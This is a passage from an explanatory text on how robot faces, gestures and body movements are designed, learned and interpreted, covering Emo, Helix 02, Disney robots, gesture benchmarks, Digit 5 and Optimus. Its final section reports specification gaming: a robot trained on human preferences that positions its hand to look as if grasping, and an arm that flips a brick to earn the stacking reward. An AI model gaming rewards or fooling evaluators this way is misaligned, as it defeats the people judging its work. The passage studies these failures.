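Hu and colleagues tested the system on three sentences written by ChatGPT. They measured the average squared difference between the 16-number codes of the synthetic video and those of the real robot, so a lower value means a closer match.

| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
| Lips shifted by 0.033 seconds | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
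| Lips shifted by 0.5 seconds | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
| Photograph with the nearest landmarks | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random commands from the training data | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Jaw opens with the loudness of the audio | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

The full system wins by a wide margin, but the measure favours it. Its transformer was trained to reproduce mouths from these same codes, while the loudness method moves only the jaw and never uses them. The measure also compares the robot with Wav2Lip's video rather than with a human mouth, so the robot scores well even when it copies a wrong lip shape from the video.

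The researchers also showed 1,300 people a synthetic reference video, made with a different lip-sync program, and three videos of the robot, and asked each person to pick the robot video that matched the reference best. People chose the full system 62.5% of the time, the loudness method 23.2% and the nearest-landmark method 14.4%. Random choices would give each about 33%. This is better evidence than the table, because it relies on people's judgement rather than the system's own codes. It also casts some doubt on the table, because people preferred the loudness method to the nearest-landmark method even though the loudness method did worst on the distance measure, behind even random commands.

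The two tests showed that the learned system beats a flapping jaw and a crude search through photographs, but neither compared it with a good set of written rules. Earlier engineers had linked speech sounds to hand-designed lip movements, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can produce accurate lip motion but need a lot of manual tuning.

The language test has a similar limit. The robot spoke one sentence in English and one in each of ten languages unseen in training: French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. The average errors for these languages stayed within the range of variation for English. But the transformer receives pictures of mouths that Wav2Lip has already fitted to the sound, not the sound itself, and a rounded lip in French can look much like one in English. The result is good evidence that the robot can copy the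 mouth shapes in those videos, but the team would have to ask French speakers whether its French looks right.

Some sounds remained difficult in English too. Lipson said in the announcement that the team had particular trouble with "B" and with sounds that need puckered lips, such as "W". The designers had anticipated the problem with "b" and written the closure penalty partly to address it, but training did not fully achieve what they wanted.

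### What people still chose

Nobody typed in the motor positions for a smile or for the word "blue". In that sense the expressions were not programmed. People nevertheless made a series of choices that shaped what the faces do:

- They designed the skin. Emo's is blue because the team hoped to avoid the *uncanny valley*, the unease that people tend to feel at a face that is almost but not quite human.
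- They decided where the motors go. Hu and colleagues designed the lip mechanism to cover 24 consonants and 16 vowels and sorted the mouth shapes into 12 groups, so knowledge of speech went into the hardware before any training. This choice may not always stay with people, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots*, present a system that designs the mechanism automatically.
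- They selected the training data. Emo's babbling contained only symmetrical expressions, because the team thought these would cover most situations and keep the model small. The inverse model thus had no examples of a lopsided smirk. People also picked the videos from which Emo learned what an approaching smile looks like.
- They wrote the loss functions, including the extra penalty for lips that fail to close.
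- They determined when the face moves and in response to what. The lips move when the system receives speech. Emo's motors receive the prediction of the other person's expression, which amounts to a rule that the robot should show whatever the person is about to show.

The designers decided that Emo should smile back, and of their choices this one matters most for the claim that Emo was not programmed. Training determined how Emo smiles and how early it can predict a person's smile. But the same two networks could have made the head frown at every smile if someone had added a few lines of code between them.

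Emo is therefore easier to predict from its design than the Lausanne robots, whose code did not determine what blue light would mean. Someone who knows how Emo's networks connect can predict that it will smile when a person starts to smile, but not the exact position of each motor or which faces the predictor will get wrong.

HAPI, a system from 2025, leaves a different part to training. It learns from human preferences: people compare pairs of robot expressions and choose the one that conveys an emotion better, and a network learns to give the preferred faces higher scores. A common formula for learning from such choices is

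P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two faces. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points for A gives about 88%. A search can then look for motor settings with a high score. HAPI's designers specify which emotion the face should convey and leave its appearance to the people who compare the pictures. Breazeal's team had to decide for themselves what a happy Kismet looked like, and Emo takes its expression from whoever is in front of it.

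### What a learned smile shows about the robot

An observer who sees Emo smile learns mostly about the person facing it. If the predictor is working, the smile means that the person's face has begun to move in a way that usually ends in a smile. The person does not have to be in the room, since the team trained and tested the predictor on videos. Lipson has said that he can't help smiling back at a robot that "spontaneously smiles" at him. The design makes Emo's smile depend on the human face, though it may feel spontaneous because it can arrive before the person is aware of having started to smile.

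Kismet's smile was more informative about the robot itself. It reflected numbers in the program that stood for how things were going, and an observer could check the smile against them. Calling one of those numbers valence doesn't establish that it has anything to do with happiness. Still, Kismet's face displayed a simple internal state of some kind, while Emo's designers gave it no such state to display. A smile from HAPI shows that the face scores well with the people who judged it, which would be true whatever was happening inside the robot.

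A robot like Emo could still have internal states that its designers didn't describe, since trained networks can compute things that nobody named. But its smile is not evidence of such a state, because the path from a person's facial landmarks to a prediction and then to the motors already explains it. Evidence would have to come from something else, such as activations that track the robot's own situation and also affect what it does when no one is smiling at it.

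The lip system separates the display from any inner state even more clearly. In one test sentence, the robot said that emotions and consciousness were beyond its current capabilities. The clip in which it said that its design was "not to feel or be conscious" received the highest rating of all 13, with 72% of viewers preferring the full system's lips. ChatGPT had written the words, and the lips followed the audio, so they would have matched a sentence professing emotion just as well.

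Hu and colleagues warn that designers could exploit robots like Emo to win the trust of unsuspecting users, and they are most concerned about children, older adults and people with cognitive decline. A study of a robot's face and software cannot show how people interpret its expressions.

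## Gestures and body movements learned from recordings of people

Eva and Emo learned to control their faces by making random movements in front of a camera. A walking robot can't learn this way with its whole body, at least outside a simulation, because almost any random set of commands would tip it over. Its builders usually start from recordings of people instead. The recordings shape how the robot moves, possibly including habits that nobody on the team asked for.

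### Fitting a movement to another body

In *motion capture*, cameras or worn sensors record the angles of a person's joints many times a second. The builders then adapt the movement to the robot's proportions, which is called *retargeting*. Suppose a person touches a table 50 cm in front of the shoulder, and the robot's arm is three quarters as long. If the robot copies the person's joint angles, its arm has the same shape, but its hand stops at 37.5 cm, short of the table. If it copies the position of the hand, it reaches the table but has to straighten its elbow more. Copying the angles is probably better for a wave, and copying the hand's position is probably better for a grasp, so somebody has to decide which to preserve.

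A retargeted movement is a series of poses and doesn't specify the forces needed to keep the robot upright. A *tracking policy* takes the poses as targets and supplies these forces. Its reward is higher the more closely the robot follows the poses without falling. Other networks generate new poses, for example from speech, but the robot still needs a controller to carry them out.

### The three layers of Helix 02

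Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, uses a tracking policy as the lowest layer of Helix 02, a VLA from 2026. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers. The top layer, System 2, takes in the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and outputs numbers that encode a goal. System 1 combines these numbers with camera images, fingertip touch readings and joint positions, and outputs a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, the tracking policy, turns the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

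System 0 is small, with 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mainly weights). Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of retargeted human motion, entirely in simulation, using over 200,000 parallel environments with randomly varied physical properties. System 0 learned to follow whatever the recorded people did, so engineers did not have to write separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching, or define a good walk in a formula. The recordings now provide that definition, and one person would need about six months of working days to watch them all.

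According to Figure, System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An engineer could have searched that code for a rule about, say, the hips, but System 0's 10 million weights contain no written rules to search for.

The first version, which Figure's *Helix* presented in 2025, had only the upper layers, Systems 1 and 2, and controlled only the upper body. It learned by imitation from about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour. A model that handles images and text generated, from clips of the recordings, the instruction that might have led to each action, so the pairing of words with movements also came partly from a trained model.

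### Hips, feet and a reported nod

Figure filmed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher, a four-minute task with 61 actions. When its hands were full, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure presents this as using the whole body as a tool, but doesn't say whether anyone had demonstrated these movements.

The decision to use the hip must depend on the upper layers, because System 0 receives no images and so has no information about drawers. The upper layers may have copied a person who closed drawers this way, as people with full hands often do, or they may have combined simpler movements into something new. Copying seems more likely. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, a May 2026 demonstration of two robots tidying a room, a robot presses a bin's pedal with its foot. Figure says that the robots learned the new behaviours in that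 demonstration "just by adding new data". The people they copied may not have been teleoperators. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that Helix learned to navigate homes from video that people recorded while doing their chores, with no robot demonstrations.

The two robots in the bedroom film run the same policy and make a bed together without exchanging messages. In 2025 a pair of Figure's robots had coordinated through instructions, such as one to hand over a bag of cookies, but Figure says each robot now infers its partner's intent "from motion alone". Soha's *Hai cỗ máy Helix*, a Vietnamese news report, describes the robots nodding in confirmation before they pull the blanket flat. 24tv.ua's *Figure показала роботов, которые вместе убрали комнату и застелили кровать* also says they used nods as visual signals. Figure's own account of the demonstration doesn't mention a nod.

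A dip of the head may not be a signal. The robot's main cameras are in its head, and in 2025 Figure described Helix following its hands with its head, so a robot about to pull a blanket might be looking down at it. Two human demonstrators may also have nodded to each other, and the policy could reproduce the nod even if it had no effect on the other robot. By the standard that Mitri and colleagues applied to the Lausanne robots' lights, a nod is a signal only if it affects the partner and arose because of that effect. Hiding one robot's head from the other and checking whether their timing suffers would test the first condition. No such test appears in Figure's account or the two news reports.

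There is little independent evidence about any of this. When Figure introduced Figure 03, the robot that runs Helix 02, The Decoder noted that independent benchmarks were lacking and that every demonstration had come from the company. After a later film of a living room, Elon Musk asked publicly whether someone was operating the robot remotely. Chief executive Brett Adcock said the system was built to work autonomously, but Particle.news' *Figure AI Posts Helix 02 Humanoid Demo Claiming Fully Autonomous Home Chores* lists Figure's explanation of the behaviour as unverified. Even a true claim of autonomy is narrower than it might seem. Figure's engineer Jenna Reher told IEEE Spectrum that "fully autonomous" in an earlier demonstration meant that the team put the robot on the ground, started the task and gave no other input. A robot could meet that definition in a room arranged exactly as it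 was in training.

Soha reports that some unnamed experts think the system may depend too heavily on a carefully staged starting arrangement, and that the robots may be reacting to anticipated scenarios rather than understanding each other's intentions. The objection is plausible but comes without evidence. It could be true even without a hand-written script, since the policy may have learned where the bed stands, like the arm that reaches 30 cm to the right. Moving the bed and counting every attempt would help to settle the matter. Figure has since shown a newer version, Helix 2.5, tidying rooms in which it had not trained. Gubailovsky reports in *Роботы-гуманоиды Helix осваивают уборку в незнакомых домах* that its actions are still limited to a fixed programme.

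### Disney's walking characters

With a Disney robot, it is much easier to find out where a nod came from, because an animator made it and an operator pressed a button. Grandia, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character*, describe a two-legged robot 66 cm tall, with antennas and glowing eyes. Animators designed its walk at several speeds, along with short sequences that include a "happy dance" and a "tantrum". The team then trained separate policies for standing, for walking and for each short sequence, with the reward

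r = r(imitation) + r(regularization) + r(survival)

The imitation part of the reward compares the simulated robot with the animation. One of its terms is exp(−200d²), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the torso and its position in the animation. This term equals 1 for a perfect match, about 0.61 at 5 cm and 0.14 at 10 cm. Other terms compare joint angles, speeds and when each foot touches the ground. The regularisation part penalises strain on the motors and abrupt changes in their commands, and the survival part adds a fixed bonus for every step before the robot falls.

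Training finds the joint targets that earn this reward while the simulation pushes the robot and varies its mass and the friction of the floor. The real robot follows the animation closely, but when someone pushes it, it departs from the animator's footsteps to regain its balance in a way that no animator specified.

Grandia and colleagues also tested what the animations contribute by removing most of them from the reward. When the reward covered the commanded walking speed but not the animated leg movements, the robot learned to shuffle its feet rapidly. When they restored the timing of the footsteps, it stepped properly but held its torso stiff and upright. Both versions moved at the commanded speed, but neither walked like the character the animators had in mind.

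System 0 and the Disney policies both learn by tracking, but the Disney animators chose each movement for what it would convey. Some of the expression is programmed directly rather than learned. A rule links the antennas and eyes to the walking speed, so that near top speed the antennas duck back and the eyes narrow to suggest exertion. *Olaf* (2025) describes Disney's robot of the snowman from *Frozen*, which has the same division. Trained policies handle walking and standing, and a separate system moves the arms, mouth, eyes and eyebrows.

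The first robot ran for about ten hours in public without a fall. Bystanders often assumed it could perceive them and asked questions such as "can the robot really see me?" Its policies receive no camera images. The person with the remote control could see the bystanders and chose where the robot looked.

### Gestures that look human but do not fit the speech

An animator can't prepare a gesture for every sentence a talking robot might say, so researchers train networks to generate gestures from speech, using recordings of people in conversation. The GENEA (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) Challenges, first held in 2020, compared such networks on shared data. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second challenge, held in 2022.

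Ten teams received the same 18 hours of motion capture with audio and transcripts. The organisers showed every system's output on the same animated figure, which had no eyes or mouth, so that differences in ratings would come from the movement. Some systems animated the full body and others only the upper body. The raters did not know which system had produced each clip.

To measure human-likeness, the organisers removed the sound and asked people to rate each clip from 0 to 100. They needed a different design to measure fit to the speech, because raters in 2020 seemed to be swayed by how natural the movement looked. Those raters had watched clips with sound and been told to judge only how well the movement suited the speech. One set of clips, which paired real human movement with the wrong speech and was meant to mark the bottom of the scale, came second, ahead of every artificial system.

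In 2022, raters instead saw two clips with the same speech and with movement from the same source. In one clip the movement belonged to that speech, and in the other it belonged to a different passage. Raters chose the better match or called it a tie. If M, T and X are the numbers of choices for the matched clip, for a tie and for the mismatched clip, the score is

(M + T/2) / (M + T + X)

Full-body motion capture received 590 matched choices, 138 ties and 163 mismatched choices, a score of 74.0% with each tie counted as half. Gestures unrelated to the speech would score about 50%, however natural they looked. The table gives the results for motion capture and three of the systems.

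| Source of the movement | Human-likeness (median) | Fit to speech |
|---|---|---|
| Full body, motion capture | 70 | 74.0% |
| Full body, system FSA | 71 | 57.1% |
| Full body, system FSH | 36 | 60.5% |
| Upper body, motion capture | 63 | 75.4% |
| Upper body, system USQ | 69 | 59.7% |

The best systems looked at least as human as the recordings, partly because the recordings were shown on a faceless figure with imperfect finger tracking and didn't look entirely human either. But the systems' gestures fitted the speech far less well than the real ones did. Real gestures scored 24 points above chance, while FSA's scored about 7. FSH looked much less human than FSA, but its gestures fitted the speech at least as well.

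Gestures can look human without fitting the speech, because human-likeness depends only on the movement. Small, smooth hand movements at natural intervals will look human whatever the speaker is talking about. To match the sentence "the fish was this long", the robot would have to spread its hands at the right word. Examples that teach this are rare, and the same sentence may go with different gestures, or none, in different recordings. A network can therefore learn how people generally gesture without learning when a particular gesture is called for.

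Automatic measures may miss this failure entirely. Of the five that Kucherenko and colleagues tested, only the Fréchet gesture distance tracked ratings of human-likeness better than chance:

‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Another network first reduces each stretch of movement to a list of features. μ is the average of these features and Σ describes how they vary together, with the subscript r for real movement and g for generated movement. tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because the formula uses only averages and variation, swapping the generated gestures among sentences so that every sentence had the wrong one would leave the distance unchanged.

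*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023) added a test of whether the movement suited the behaviour of a conversation partner. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) also compares models under shared conditions, running them all on the same test speech and rendering their output in the same way. The test speech comes from a set of about 60 hours by 25 speakers.

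Evidence from physical robots is more limited. *Vision-Language System using Open-Source LLMs for Gestures in Medical Interpreter Robots* (2026) compared its gestures with those of an earlier method, Semantic Gesticulator, by showing 26 people clips of a robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, its gestures scored 5.78 against 5.24 for human-likeness and 5.20 against 4.76 for fit to the speech. The result for fit is hard to interpret because raters scored the clips directly, without a mismatched version for comparison. As in 2020, some of the gain may come from movement that looked better.

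For *RoboGesture* (2026), a system for humanoids, 100 people compared pairs of clips and judged rhythm and meaning separately. The 2022 challenge had combined the two in one question. In *GestAdapt* (2026), 30 participants judged gestures first on a simulated human skeleton and then, after retargeting, on a physical robot, where limits on the available space can change the movement.

People notice when a robot's gestures are unrelated to its words. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used people's feedback to refine gestures on the humanoid robot Pepper. Participants criticised movements that seemed unrelated to the meaning, as well as jerky or exaggerated ones. They were more tolerant of a robot that did too little, especially if it left out unnecessary arm movements and moved its head naturally. A designer who can't get the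 meaning right might therefore do better to make the robot gesture less.

### Tracing a movement to its examples

When a robot does something unexpected, its builders may want to know which recordings caused it. The most direct test is to delete one recording, retrain the robot and see what changes. In the cup example, this would identify the one demonstration with the cup at 35 cm, because the other 200 are interchangeable. With a large data set, retraining for every recording would take far too long.

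Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the answer without retraining. They use *influence functions*, which calculate how a trained network would change if one example counted slightly more. They first let the policy attempt the task several times and mark each rollout as a success or a failure. For each moment in a rollout, they estimate how much extra weight on a given moment of a demonstration would have raised the probability of what the robot did (strictly, the logarithm of that probability). Adding these estimates up over all pairs of moments gives a total A for the demonstration and that rollout. The influence of the demonstration on success is then

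I = (1/m) Σ (R/H) × A

where m is the number of rollouts, H is the number of steps in each, and R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed rollouts gets a negative score. The builders can remove the worst ones and train again.

In one test on a real arm, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if it stood free and vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull mostly occurred in front of a white background, and the trained robot used the background as a shortcut. When the background was white, it often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 rollouts (44%). After the team used CUPID to find the misleading demonstrations and retrained the robot without them, it succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%). The samples are small, but a difference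 that large is unlikely to be chance. A rival method, which compares what successful and failed rollouts look like, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book rather than the background.

In another test, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin two thirds of the time and otherwise picked it up and placed it. The trained robot always slid it, and failed every time after the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the retrained robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts. Every demonstration in both data sets had completed its task, so the researchers could not have found the problem by looking for failed demonstrations.

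The method scores each demonstration separately, although several may matter only in combination. Calculating the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, and they are noisy when based on few rollouts. Pruning doesn't always help, either. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

Agia and colleagues studied tasks that either succeed or fail, and a gesture usually does neither, but the first part of their calculation doesn't depend on the outcome. Figure's engineers could take the moment when a robot dips its head and rank the demonstrations by how much they raised the probability of that movement. If the top ones showed people nodding to each other, the robot would probably be imitating them, and retraining it without those demonstrations would test this. The method would work only for layers that learned by imitation, as System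 1 did in 2025, because CUPID's formula assumes a policy that copies demonstrated actions. System 0 learned from a reward for tracking, so to trace one of its movements, Figure would need another method or would have to retrain it without some of the 1,000 hours of data.

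## What onlookers read into robot gestures: Digit 5 and Optimus

A robot's builders can sometimes trace a movement to the recordings behind it, but most people who see a robot gesture have seen only a short video. When a warehouse robot called Digit 5 crouched as a person approached, headlines described it as cowering, but the published descriptions of the robot explain the crouch better than fear does. When Tesla's humanoid Optimus raised both hands to its head and toppled over, viewers concluded that a hidden operator had just taken off a headset. They may well be right, but nobody has confirmed it.

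### Why Digit 5 sits down

Agility Robotics, a company in Oregon, unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier models had to work behind physical barriers. Agility wants Digit 5 to work near people without such barriers. If someone comes close, the robot can move aside, stop or sit down.

In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that the robot in Agility's promotional video "cowers in apparent fear" when a person comes round a corner. In *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, Pearl (2026) thought the movement looked like "a display of deep respect for humanity", but allowed that it might not be one. Both writers were partly joking, but fear and respect are quite different, and the crouch is consistent with either.

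Agility's release, which Pearl quotes, describes a robot that uses AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor to detect people, and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The company's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the robot can take "a variety of different mitigations" depending on the kind of human presence it detects. In safety engineering, a mitigation is a measure that makes harm, in this case to the person, less likely or less severe.

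Sitting down is a sensible mitigation for a legged robot. A two-legged robot stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance, whereas a wheeled robot can usually cut its power and stay where it is. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, which predates the launch, describes an earlier Digit that would fall if it had trouble communicating with its external safety controller. Agility later added a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a gentle stop without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains.

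A seated robot also has less far to fall. The energy that a fall releases is at most about

E = mgh

where m is the robot's mass, g is 9.8 m/s² and h is the height of its centre of mass. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is 1 m above the floor when it stands and 0.5 m when it sits (both figures are guesses), sitting down cuts the energy from about 1,260 joules to about 630. It also shortens the distance at which the robot could topple onto someone.

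Digit 5's crouch protects the person who is approaching, unlike fear, which normally protects the animal that feels it. A looser definition of fear, as any state that makes a machine hold back when someone comes near, would also include a lift door reopening for a late passenger.

### Learned detection and chosen responses

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a speaker from Agility says the robot first has to recognise "a human, not a stone pillar", and then take appropriate action, such as powering off parts of itself.

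The recognition is almost certainly learned, because no engineer could write down every way a person might look to a camera, including in a helmet or half hidden by a pallet. Agility Robotics also mentions measuring the performance of its AI models and watching for "model drift", a decline that distribution shift can cause. The detection runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer inside the robot.

Engineers chose how Digit 5 responds when someone gets too close. Koetsier's *Agility Launches Digit 5* (2026) and techAU both mention a safety controller separate from the rest of the system, and according to techAU, this controller triggers the response. Earlier Digits had a dedicated industrial computer that could intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*, a Turkish news report from Türkiye Gazetesi, calls the reaction "programmed",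 and its headline attributes it to a safety system, not fear. According to the report, the robot slows down when a person comes dangerously near, then stops, sits or switches off its motors if the distance keeps shrinking.

The word "programmed" may be too simple for the movement itself. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a model that Agility developed with NVIDIA's simulation software to control Digit's whole body. The page isn't specifically about Digit 5, but if the new robot has a similar controller, engineers decided that it should sit, and training settled how its knees bend and what its arms do on the way down. Those details probably made viewers think of cowering, though perhaps nobody designed them.

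Reading the crouch as fear could also mislead a worker about when the robot is safe. A frightened animal tends to notice people and keep away from them, but Digit 5 sits down only if its detector registers a person. If the detector misses someone, the robot carries on as if the aisle were empty. Agility has given it lights and sounds that warn people when it is about to move, and these are a better guide to its next action than its posture.

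No one outside Agility yet knows how reliably the detector works near people. The video is the company's own. Early access for customers should begin in the first half of 2027. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable than similar wheeled machines and pose a bigger safety risk near people.

### The fall in Miami

In early December 2025, Tesla held an event called "Autonomy Visualized" at its store in Miami, where an Optimus robot handed out bottles of water. A video on Reddit shows the robot knocking some bottles over, raising both hands towards its head and falling backwards.

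Electrek's *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo* (2025) describes a grasping motion, "as if pulling an object off its head", though the robot wore nothing there. The article concludes that an operator had probably removed a virtual-reality headset while still connected to the robot. IBTimes UK's *Optimus' Fall Reveals Tesla's Autonomy Hype is Just Human Control* (2025) calls the fall and the gesture the "most damning proof yet" that Tesla had not achieved real autonomy. But BGR's *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed* describes the same gesture as hands raised in "mock disbelief", as a person might react after spilling the bottles.

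Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) is more careful in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, writing that nobody knows what actually happened and that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had denied in October that anyone was operating Optimus in two martial-arts demonstrations, but those denials came before the Miami event. No one has confirmed whether anyone was controlling the robot, whether that person took off a headset, or why the robot fell.

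The suspicion that a person was controlling Optimus has a precedent. At a Tesla event in 2024, people remotely controlled at least some of the Optimus robots that served drinks and played games with guests. Tesla hadn't advertised this, although a voice from one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. Tesla has also trained its robots using workers who wore headsets and motion-capture suits.

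### An operator or an operator's habit

If an operator was steering Optimus live, the operator taking off their headset would explain the gesture. The headset shows the operator what the robot's cameras see, and the robot copies the operator's hands. People usually take off a headset by gripping both sides and lifting, so a robot still copying them would grip the air beside its own head. It is less clear why an operator would do this in the middle of a demonstration, and Electrek doesn't explain it.

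A learned policy could make the same movement with no operator connected. If workers wore headsets to record demonstrations and took the headsets off before the recording stopped, many recordings would end with two hands rising to the head unless someone trimmed the files. A policy trained on them might learn to make that movement after the last bottle, or after a task has gone wrong. Nobody would have intended the gesture, and it would serve no purpose on a robot without a headset. This explanation requires that the recording system tracked the hands while the headset came off, that the team left those moments in, and that the scene in Miami resembled them closely enough to trigger the movement. No public evidence shows that any of these things happened.

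The gesture might also have been an attempt to keep balance. A robot tipping backwards may throw up its arms to shift its weight, and engineers could also write a rule that protects the head in a fall. Electrek places the hand movement just before the fall, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a robot can start to lose its balance before a viewer would notice.

How far the gesture should change someone's mind depends on how likely it is under each explanation. Write T for live teleoperation, L for a learned policy acting alone and g for the gesture. Then

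P(T | g) / P(L | g) = [P(T) / P(L)] × [P(g | T) / P(g | L)]

The first ratio on the right is how much more likely teleoperation seemed before the gesture, and the second is how much more often the gesture occurs under teleoperation. As an invented example, suppose both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, operators take off the headset mid-task in one run out of 200, and a policy makes the same movement in one run out of 2,000. The odds of teleoperation are then 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If untrimmed recordings led the policy to make the movement in one run out of 400, the odds would fall to 2 to 1 and the probability to 67%.

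Teleoperation still seems more likely, because Tesla had used it at an earlier event and the other explanation requires more coincidences. But the gesture isn't proof as long as nobody outside Tesla knows how often its policies make a robot raise its hands to its head.

An operator and a policy may also have controlled the robot together. A person can steer a humanoid's arms while a trained policy keeps it upright, in which case the operator could have raised the hands and the fall could have resulted from the policy failing to keep the robot balanced.

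### Evidence that would settle it

The same movement can come from a written rule, a live operator or a learned policy, and its appearance alone does not show which one produced it. But each origin would leave different evidence.

| Origin | Command log | With the operator disconnected | Over repeated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A named response and its trigger | Gesture still occurs | Nearly every time the trigger occurs |
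| Live operator | Hand targets from the operator's equipment | Gesture disappears | Depends on the operator |
| Learned policy | Hand targets from the network | Gesture still occurs | At some rate that varies with the scene |

A command log is a timed record of the targets sent to each joint and, ideally, of which program sent them. It would be the best evidence, since it covers the incident itself, but the company usually controls it. A log of the targets alone would be much less useful, because either a person or a neural network could have sent the same numbers.

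Outsiders could look at network traffic instead. A teleoperated robot sends out video and receives commands many times a second, and someone nearby with radio equipment might detect this exchange even if it were encrypted. Steady traffic would not prove that an operator was in control, because engineers may just be watching the cameras, or the policy may run on a computer elsewhere. The absence of any incoming traffic, wireless or wired, would be more conclusive evidence against live teleoperation, which requires sending the robot commands.

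Cutting the connection is a less decisive test than the table suggests. Agility Robotics built Digit to come to a controlled stop if it loses communication, so a robot that stops when the link fails may still have been generating its own movements. Other robots handle a lost connection less well. In August 2026, a humanoid was filmed thrashing about at Beijing's World Robot Conference. People described it as a tantrum, but reports attributed the movement to a lost remote connection. Disney's animators had deliberately given their two-legged robot a tantrum, so flailing can be either a rehearsed performance or a fault.

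For repeated trials, Tesla could put the same robot, with the same software, behind the same table, disconnect any operator, and knock over the bottles. If the hands went up again, a policy or a rule could clearly produce the gesture alone, though that wouldn't prove that one did so in Miami. If they never went up in n trials, the highest plausible rate p (at 95% confidence) would be the solution of

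(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 30 trials this is about 10%, and with 300 about 1%, so a rare habit could go unseen in a long series of tests. Two other useful checks would be to search the demonstrations for hands that rise to the head and to trace the gesture back to particular recordings.

Trials can also separate the designed and learned parts of a single movement. If Digit 5 sat down in response to a coat on a stand, the safety response would have worked as the engineers intended, and the error would be in how the detector had learned to recognise people.

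## Robots that earned the reward without doing the task

When people's judgements of short videos determine a robot's reward, training can reinforce behaviour that they mistake for success. OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two clips looked better. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

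### A hand in front of the camera

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, in which three processes run at the same time. The policy attempts the task, and training adjusts it to raise a predicted reward. A program sends a person pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better one or calls them equal. A second network, the reward predictor, is trained on these answers. It uses the same kind of formula as HAPI's comparisons of faces, and each clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that a person will prefer one clip never exceeds 95%, however much higher its score is.

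With this method, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour to make. The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a backflip that OpenAI considered much less elegant.

In the grasping task, the evaluators saw a flat picture with few clues to depth, so a hand in front of an object looked much like a hand around it. They preferred clips that seemed to show a grasp, so the predictor learned to give those positions a high reward, and the policy learned to reach them. This could have happened even if the training loop worked as designed, because the evaluators' answers depended on how the scene looked. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", but the behaviour can be explained without intention, as with the robots that evolved to stay dark near food.

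The designers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to judge how far the hand was from the object. A second camera at the side would probably have helped too.

### A brick turned upside down

A reward that engineers write themselves can fail in a similar way. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. While designing the reward, they found that the arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead.

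According to DeepMind (2020), the reward was the height of the red brick's underside while the robot wasn't touching the brick. Suppose both bricks are 4 cm tall, ignoring the studs. When the red brick is upright on the table, its underside is at 0 cm. Stacking it on the blue brick raises the underside to 4 cm. Turning it upside down on the table also puts the underside at 4 cm, because that side is now on top. Flipping therefore earns the same reward as stacking and is far easier.

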